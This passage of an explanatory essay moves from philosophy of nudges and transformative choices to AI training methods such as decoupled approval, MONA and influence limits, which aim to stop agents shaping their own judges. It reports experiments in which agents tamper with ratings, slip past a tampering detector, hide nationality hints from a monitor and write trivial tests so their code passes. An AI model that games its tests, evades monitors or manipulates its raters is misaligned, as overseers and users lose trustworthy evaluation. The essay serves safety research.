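Sugden (2017), in *Better off, as judged by themselves*, finds this survey too easy to pass. It asked about any problem of any size in any part of life, and it began with "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather see how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers were using a button to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week. That is one user in 900 a week, or at most 6% over a year. Use of such tools depends heavily on the setting, however. Most people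 who were offered optional time limits in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment used them.

Sugden's other reply matters more for later approval. Sunstein describes Thomas, who is unsure about an operation and agrees to it after his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Thomas would have refused if the doctor had stressed what he could lose by having it, and Sunstein supposes that he would be content either way. Sugden doubts that the contentment would last. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that emphasises the risks, and wish he had said no. If framing can sway people's choices, it can also sway their answers when they are surveyed about those choices later. A choice architect who also writes the survey could then influence both what people choose and how they later judge it.

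Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, worry that approval after the fact would license manipulation. Some researchers have recommended smaller plates in cafeterias, arguing that large ones trick the eye and lead people to take too much food. They found that customers were just as satisfied with small plates. But plate size also suggests how much it is normal to eat, so the small plates may have corrected an illusion or added a new pressure to conform, and customers could be satisfied in either case.

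Fabian and Dold would rely instead on preferences that people have formed by trying things and noticing how they feel. Someone who wants to be an astronaut might find that she loves her astrochemistry course but always skips the gym, and gradually settle on a career in research. Preferences formed this way are fairly stable, so a nudge can help people act on preferences they already have instead of creating new ones. This is a promising standard for careers and perhaps for diets. It probably wouldn't help Mary, since Fabian and Dold admit that their theory explains little about why people choose one brand of butter over another.

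### Becoming a vampire

A health plan leaves Mary much the same person, but the philosopher L. A. Paul is interested in choices that change the person who makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* follows Paul in defining a transformative experience as one that both teaches a person what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and changes their core preferences, their goals or the way they live. Paul's main example is becoming a parent.

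In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. These vampires are immortal, fast and strong, and they drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. Your friends and family have all become vampires already, and when you ask them for advice, they tell you it's the best thing ever.

Your friends are judging as vampires, even though they have tried both lives. If conversion makes people love being vampires, your friends would give the same testimony whether or not a human had any reason to want to become one. You might also be perfectly happy if you said no, and you'd then be judging as a human.

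Suppose a government made conversion the default, and most people didn't bother to opt out. Nearly all of them would approve afterwards, so the nudge would pass Thaler and Sunstein's test. Sunstein, one of the test's inventors, raised this problem with Paul in a 2019 paper. In *As Judged by Themselves*, a 2025 law review article, they conclude that the test is "indeterminate" for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think looking directly at people's welfare may settle such cases, despite serious questions about whether anyone can measure two such different lives on one scale.

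Paul also makes the stronger claim that nobody can rationally choose whether to become a vampire or a parent unless they value finding out what it's like, however it turns out. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of her book, finds this surprising. Several philosophers reply that people can learn a good deal about parenthood beforehand, for instance by bringing up a much younger sibling. Paul answers that parenthood is no longer transformative for someone who has already learned that much.

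The problem for later approval remains even if these critics are right. You could know exactly what a vampire's life feels like and still not know whether to judge it by your present values or by the ones you would have as a vampire.

### When expected gladness is a reason to act

Harman would be glad the next day if she spent the evening on her philosophy paper, and she explains why her gladness is a good guide in that case. Things will go better if she works, which is both why she will be glad and why working is the right choice. Her expected gladness is a sign of a reason to work that she has anyway.

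When a choice creates an attachment, a person can reasonably be glad of it afterwards without having had a good reason to make it. Harman imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad that it exists, even if she can see that her life would have gone much better had she waited. Harman thinks her gladness would be entirely reasonable. It wouldn't require a drug, misleading evidence or a false belief. But it would depend on love for a particular child, which she doesn't yet have at fourteen, so her later reason for being glad isn't a reason for her to conceive now.

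Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable after a choice and unreasonable before it, even if the person has learned nothing misleading in between. Expecting to be glad about an act later is still some evidence that the act is right, but several things can cancel that evidence. The gladness may be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. It may also come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become, as seems to be the case for the happy vampires.

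The girl would probably be glad if she waited, too. She might have a son, Tommy, in her twenties and be unable to wish he had never been born. Harman thinks the girl can still choose wrongly even if she would be glad either way, because waiting would be far better for her and she is able to see that. Similarly, Mary would be content with either plan, but Gold may be much better for her if she has a chronic illness.

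Asking which choice would make someone *more* glad doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, but if she had one, she would find it unbearable to imagine that child not existing. If she decided against it, she would be only mildly pleased with her good sense. She would therefore be more glad after the worse decision, because she would love the child.

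Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, applies this reasoning to decisions that people make for others. He retells the story of an old French circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. "My father, bless him," the old man said on television. Even if the father had correctly predicted his son's approval, almost everyone would still think that he shouldn't have done it.

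Howard's remedy is to compare how the person would feel under each option. The clown's gladness is suspect because he may have learned to love the one career his father left him. If his father had left his legs alone, he would presumably have been glad of that too, and there would have been no reason to suspect that gladness. So the comparison favours leaving the legs alone. On this view, later approval counts most when the person would reasonably be glad of one choice and reasonably regret the other. Edna's pension meets this standard, but Mary's health plan doesn't.

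The comparison won't always give an answer. Harman and Howard both discuss hearing parents who must decide whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that would let the child perceive speech. The child may well grow up glad of whichever decision they make. Harman thinks the parents should choose the implant because deafness limits a person's life. Howard isn't convinced that a deaf life is worse, and concludes only that the parents must decide on some ground other than the child's future attitude.

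### Giving each self a vote

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) tries to repair the "as judged by themselves" test by asking what people would say after the nudge if they had all the evidence, plenty of time and no biases. That doesn't solve Paul and Sunstein's problem, because a parent who loves their child isn't making an error that more evidence would correct.

Pettigrew thinks that requiring people to approve both before and after fails too. In Pettigrew's example, someone values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If they adopt a child, everything will seem much bleaker to them, and they will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. They want to adopt beforehand and are glad afterwards that they did, and if they don't adopt, they will slightly regret it. The case even meets Howard's standard. Yet living with a slight regret in a life they value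 at 120 seems better than having no regrets in a life they value at 12.

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. Whoever is making the decision now makes it on behalf of the whole group. With just a present self and a later one, the value of an outcome is

$$U = w_{\text{now}} \, u_{\text{now}} + w_{\text{later}} \, u_{\text{later}}$$

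where each $u$ is the value that one self puts on the outcome, and the weights $w$ add up to 1. The later self is the one who would exist if that outcome came about. A nudge is legitimate if these totals favour it both before and after, using the weights that the person gives at each time.

People have some freedom in how much weight they give each of their selves. They must give every self some weight, unless that self has values they find morally abhorrent, and they might owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for them. But they may give less weight to a future self they find alien.

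Suppose the present self counts for three-quarters. The person whose life would turn bleak gets ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 from adopting and 120 from not adopting, so the government shouldn't nudge them to adopt. Pettigrew also describes someone who is happy without children and would be happier still as a parent:

| Who is judging | Life without children | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| The person now | 12 | 8 |
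| The same person after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| The same person after not adopting | 12 | 8 |

For this person, adopting is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for not adopting. After adopting, the parent would presumably give most weight to the self they have become, which favours adoption even more. So the nudge passes Pettigrew's test. This is slightly awkward, because he introduced the same story, without numbers, as one where a nudge to adopt seems wrong and the original test wrongly allows it, though his own test at least doesn't rely on the later self alone.

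### Weights and scales

The result also depends on two things that are hard to find out. One is how much weight the person gives to their later self. The other is whether an 8 from the present self means the same as an 8 from the parent. Suppose that the parent's numbers should have been a tenth as large, 0.4 and 12.8. The parent would still prefer parenthood by the same ratio. The value of adopting, which has to exceed 12 for the nudge to pass beforehand, then comes out as follows:

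| Weight on the later self | With the original numbers | With the parent's numbers divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.4 | 8.1 |
| 25% | 38 | 9.2 |
| 90% | 116 | 12.3 |

With the original numbers, adopting scores higher if the later self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight. With the smaller numbers, the later self must get more than five-sixths of the weight, even though both sets of numbers describe a parent who would make exactly the same choices.

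Pettigrew's other example is just as sensitive to scale. The person whose life turns bleak might really be worse off as a parent, or might just score everything lower. If we multiply that parent's numbers by ten, from 12 and 8 to 120 and 80, adopting is worth 126, more than not adopting. Carroll and colleagues' model had the same weakness, since Bob's scores could count for or against influence depending on the scale he used.

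A related worry is based on the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no way of combining several people's rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Pettigrew replies that the theorem doesn't apply to his method, because it uses the strength of each self's preferences and not just their order. That seems right, but it makes the method depend on comparing those strengths between selves.

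The method handles well some cases that simpler tests fail on. Pettigrew adapts one of Harman's examples, in which a woman, Deborah, has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there is no risk. She would love either child, so her love counts about equally for both options, and her present wish for a healthy child can decide between them.

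Harman's mother of four is a more troublesome case, because only one of her options would create a new attachment. Pettigrew's numbers could easily apply to her: she might value stopping at four children at 12 and having a fifth at 8, but value having the fifth at 128 once she loves it. The weighted total would then be higher for having the fifth child, even though that decision leaves the whole family worse off. She could avoid this result only by giving her later self less than a thirtieth of the weight.

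Another difficulty is that a change could win approval just by lasting a long time. Pettigrew allows people to divide the weight equally among their selves, so someone who has been human for 40 years and would be a vampire for the next 4,000 could give the human years about 1% of the weight. Pettigrew notes that making the weights add up to 1 may be implausible when one outcome contains more selves than another.

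A government would also have to find out what weights people use. It could listen to what they say about their future selves, watch how they choose, and compare them with similar people. But many people have never thought about their weights, and a nudge might set those weights for them. On one popular view of autonomy, people are free as long as, on reflection, they endorse their goals and how they came to have them. A parent whom the government nudged into adopting could easily pass that test, so relying on it would bring back the original problem. Pettigrew's objection to a nudge that sets people's weights is about power. He compares such a nudge to party propaganda in schools, and would allow it only with strong evidence that people would have set their weights in its favour themselves.

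Others would emphasize people's right to find out for themselves who they will become. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi has proposed such a right, which others may override only when something outweighs it. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) rejects the proposal, arguing among other things that it does no better than rival accounts on what we can know about life-changing choices.

The same questions about weights arise with ordinary nudges. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension, and the government would like to nudge them to pay £200. Once retired, they will almost certainly be glad of the extra money. Pettigrew points out that if this were enough to justify the nudge, the government could legitimately nudge people into any sacrifice that benefits their future selves, however unreasonable. He thinks the government should leave people alone if they have understood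 the arguments and still care much less about their retirement than about the present. If it believes that everyone's retirement is its business, it should pass a law requiring people to save.

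## Proposals that keep the evaluator independent of the agent

Pettigrew worried that a nudge could set the weights people would use to judge it. Some researchers have tried to design AI training so that an agent gains nothing by changing its judge.

### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. Asking the user to approve every action beforehand would keep an action from influencing its own rating, but it would take up far too much of their time. With decoupled approval, the rating can still come later, but it is about a separately chosen action. At each step:

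1. The agent draws two actions from its current policy, independently of each other: $a$, to carry out, and $k$, to ask about.
2. It carries out $a$, which may affect the judge.
3. The judge rates how good $k$ would have been in the original situation, taking long-term consequences into account.
4. Training adjusts the probability of $k$ according to that rating.

If $a$ puts the judge in a better mood, the benefit goes to whichever action the agent asked about. The two draws produce the same action only by chance.

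Write $\phi$ for the settings that determine the policy $\pi$, $s$ for the situation and $\tilde d$ for the rating the agent receives. The adjustment is

$$\Delta\phi = \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets its size and the last factor is the direction that makes $k$ more likely. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average adjustment is correct if carrying out $a$ shifts the rating by the same amount whatever $k$ is. The rating is then $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c$, where $\delta$ is what an unaffected judge would have said and $c$ may depend on $a$ but not on $k$. Because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently,

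$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde d\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(k \mid s)]$$

The final factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so the pushes towards different actions cancel out. The remaining adjustment is the one an unaffected judge would have produced.

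The person in Carroll and colleagues' model who becomes more generous when influenced meets this condition. That person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and influence adds 20 to both scores. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, influence scores 20 and inaction scores 5. If the agent uses decoupled approval and picks each action half the time, both scores rise by 10 on average, to 15 for inaction and 10 for influence, so inaction still scores five points higher.

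### When the judge's preferences change

Bob doesn't meet the condition, because conspiracy content makes him like that content more and inaction less. Using his scores from the earlier table, the average ratings under decoupled approval depend on how often the system already shows him the content:

| How often the system shows the content | Average rating of showing it | Average rating of doing nothing | What training favours |
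|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | −60 | −12 | Doing nothing |
| 50% of the time | 0 | −45 | Showing it |

The tipping point is about 35%. Below it, most ratings come from natural Bob, and training moves the system further towards leaving him alone. Above it, enough ratings come from influenced Bob to push the system the other way. Uesato and colleagues call actions that raise their own ratings "self-aggrandizing", and suspect that their method may still work if the agent rarely picks such actions. Bob's example supports this. The method also improves on asking about the action just taken, which would favour the content at any starting point.

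The table assumes that Bob recovers whenever the system leaves him alone. If one exposure changed him permanently, a system that showed the content only 5% of the time would still have a 64% chance of converting him within 20 steps. After that, he would always rate the content at 100 and inaction at −100, so training would favour the content.

Rohin Shah raised a general form of this objection in the Alignment Newsletter, pointing out that the experiments on decoupled approval undid any tampering at the start of each round. Shah thinks the method is probably adequate when each act of tampering does little and only many together cause harm, since training won't reinforce the first few. The method doesn't help when a single act is unacceptable, because the agent may try it once before learning anything.

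A lasting change to an evaluator does less damage if it only makes them a more generous rater, because it raises every rating equally. But the agent can't learn from an evaluator who has come to rate everything the same.

Decoupling also helps less with chatbots, because a rater has to read a reply to judge it, even if the chatbot never sent it, and reading it may change their mind. The method seems better suited to actions that a rater can assess from a neutral description, such as making a purchase or changing a setting.

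### Experiments with movable ratings

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's latest rating, so the agent can change the rating by pushing or throwing the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10.

| How the agent learned | Rounds with tampering | Average points from apples |
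|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent with no reason to tamper still knocks into the blocks sometimes, so 6% is about as low as one could expect. The penalty for detected tampering backfired because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of rounds.

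Learning from approval accounted for most of the improvement, even without decoupling. Agents that learned this way didn't add up future ratings, so they had no reason to look for blocks, though they would still throw one they met on the way to an apple. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. In a second version of the algorithm, it reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

The ratings in this world don't strictly meet the condition in the proof, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. But a trained neural network supplied the approval, and moving the blocks changed only the record of that approval. The experiment is therefore good evidence about agents that tamper with ratings, but it provides little evidence about agents that change the raters themselves.

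### Rewarding a forecast of what an action will lead to

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later. That is how an assistant could learn to spend weeks soothing Alice, since the early messages lead to better ratings at the end. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing this credit. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the agent to maximise a score for the current step alone:

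$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i, a_i) = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

The forecast matters because short-sighted training can reward bad influence. In Carroll and colleagues' news-feed model, an agent that looks only one step ahead always serves clickbait, but an overseer who foresees users' disillusionment can rate the clickbait lower immediately.

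Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simple causal model, that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control its current situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. So it gains nothing by making a later judge more lenient. It can still gain by misleading the current judge, and the researchers say that MONA doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering someone in a single reply. They hope people can catch one-step tricks more easily than tricks spread over many steps.

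### Loan applications and easy tests

In one of their experiments, a language model summarised each invented loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone whether to grant the loan. A second model penalised summaries that alluded to nationality. The researchers had biased the data so that the "correct" decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one. The applicant's finances pointed to the same decision only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

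With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4 and changing the nationality made no difference. Both models received the same rewards at each step, and their training differed only in whether the summary got credit for the decision that followed.

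Another experiment is closer to the story of Alice, because the agent set the standard for judging its own work. A model wrote ten tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was scored on how many of those tests the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned credit for the test-writing step only when its tests were valid and correct, and the resulting programs did better on the researchers' hidden tests.

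The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based their approval of each summary on the decision a separate, fixed model made after reading it. The hints about nationality came back because they swayed that model too. An overseer who tries out an agent's plan before approving it could make the same mistake by unknowingly completing a trick the agent had set up.

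Good forecasts are also hard to automate. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking a camera. In the original researchers' released data, agents cheated in 91.5% of cases after ordinary training. After MONA, they never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. That version of MONA used forecasts calculated from an ideal policy. When Heath replaced them with forecasts from a simple trained model, the agent in the best run still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for about 1,500 steps instead of roughly a million, so it may not have learned enough to cheat.

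### Forecasts or outcomes?

MONA relies on forecasts, which Liang and colleagues wanted to replace with simulated outcomes. A MONA overseer who trusts a chatbot's factual claims can be misled just as their shoppers were. Farquhar and colleagues address this disagreement, arguing that for AI systems much more capable than people, it will be safer to use forecasts and find other ways to catch misleading answers. They say rewarding outcomes can reinforce a plan that nobody understood.

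Both dangers can arise in one case. Suppose an assistant spends three weeks discouraging Alice from reading about nutrition, then suggests burgers, and she ends up content. Training on her contentment would reinforce all three weeks of discouragement. An overseer who had to judge the first message in advance would probably have rejected it, and under MONA her later contentment couldn't offset that rejection. But if the assistant had said that the reading was making her anxious and a short break would help, the overseer might have approved.

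Misleading forecasts are the bigger worry when the overseer depends on the agent for facts and the outcome is easy to check, as with the 8K television. Judging by outcomes also works better when they capture exactly what people want, as in the board game Go. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. MONA would have had trouble learning that move, because no human overseer would have seen its value in time.

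Rewarding outcomes is more dangerous when the outcome is a person's opinion and the agent has had many steps to shape it. In Alice's case, an overseer can see that keeping her away from information is a bad sign without working out how the plan will end. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages.

Advice about a career or a marriage can combine both problems, since the overseer may know only what the agent reports and the outcome may be only how the person feels. Farquhar and colleagues suggest putting more effort into forecasts, for instance by commissioning research or using a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But they warn that traders who noticed the hidden hints about nationality might correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer why.

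Liang and colleagues tested hindsight feedback on 200 people, but in the MONA experiments, language models or calculated forecasts provided the approval. The MONA experiments show that removing credit for later rewards can prevent a multi-step trick, but they do not measure how often human overseers would approve a persuasive bad plan. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because developers could still usually detect such tricks and correct the reward.

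### Final approval as a condition

Kanwal and Tran keep the person's later verdict but give it a smaller role. Their agent tries to improve an estimate of the person's well-being, and it may use only policies that the person would accept at the end. Write $\tau$ for everything that happens and $\theta_T$ for the person's final preferences. The condition is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

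where $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how dissatisfied the final self is with what happened and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction allowed. This would rule out pushing Derek into a life of poetry that he comes to hate. The condition itself also gives no extra credit for approval beyond the required level, so it doesn't reward turning a satisfied person into a delighted one.

An agent could still meet the condition by changing the person, so Kanwal and Tran limit influence as well. They compare the person's average preferences at time $t$ under the agent's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

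$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for every } t$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance, $B$ caps the total gap over time and $\delta_{\max}$ caps the gap at any one time. They treat beliefs separately from preferences. For each factual belief $b$ that affects what the person wants, the expected error $\mathcal{E}$ must not grow:

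$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

Two further requirements concern conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper values, and keeping options open when the person's preferences are uncertain.

To see how the limits work together, suppose that Alice's wish to avoid junk food is 8 out of 10 and would stay there under the baseline. Over three months, we allow a final dissatisfaction of 2, a gap of 1 in any month and a total gap of 3. The numbers are invented:

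| What the assistant does | Her wish to avoid junk food, by month | Final dissatisfaction | Largest gap | Total gap | Factual error | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds healthy recipes she likes | 8.5, 8.5, 8.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Same | Yes |
| Soothes her until she stops caring | 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | Same | No |
| Passes off ordinary burgers as low-fat | 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rises | No |
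| Tells her that a doctor has ruled out diet as the cause of her illness | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 5 | 15 | Falls | No |

Final approval alone would allow all four, and making it the target would rank the recipes last. The limit on false belief blocks the lie about the burgers. The limits on influence block the soothing, but unfortunately they also block the doctor's finding, which changes Alice's wishes even more than the soothing does.

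### Choices left open

A different baseline would allow the AI to tell Alice about the doctor's finding. If $\pi_0$ is a good human dietitian, who would also have told her, the gap is zero. But if $\pi_0$ is the advertising that Alice would otherwise have seen, soothing her might not count as influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences are already becoming harmful, as in addiction.

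The limit on total influence counts a lasting change again at every step, so a small change can exceed it if the interaction lasts long enough. The recipes shift Alice's wishes by only half a point, yet they would exceed the budget of 3 in the seventh month. The formula also compares averages, so it can miss changes in opposite directions. If a policy were equally likely to move Alice to 10 or to 6, her average would stay at 8 and the measured gap would be zero, even though the policy was certain to change her.

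It is also unclear how to measure the distance between preferences. Nobody can observe Alice's preferences directly, so Kanwal and Tran suggest that developers could compare how people would act in a fixed situation. If Alice stopped caring about her health but still bought the same groceries out of habit, this measure would show no change. The estimate of her well-being has a similar weakness, because it also comes from her behaviour and feedback. The agent could stay within the limits and still raise the estimate without making her better off.

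Kanwal and Tran ran no experiments, but researchers can measure average gaps by randomly assigning people to different systems. For example, if the neutral chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study is the baseline, the 0.19-point gap in satisfaction with real-world social interactions is an estimate of how far the flattering chatbot shifted people's judgment of others. Whether that shift is too large depends on $\delta_{\max}$, which no experiment can set because it depends partly on how much influence people are willing to accept.
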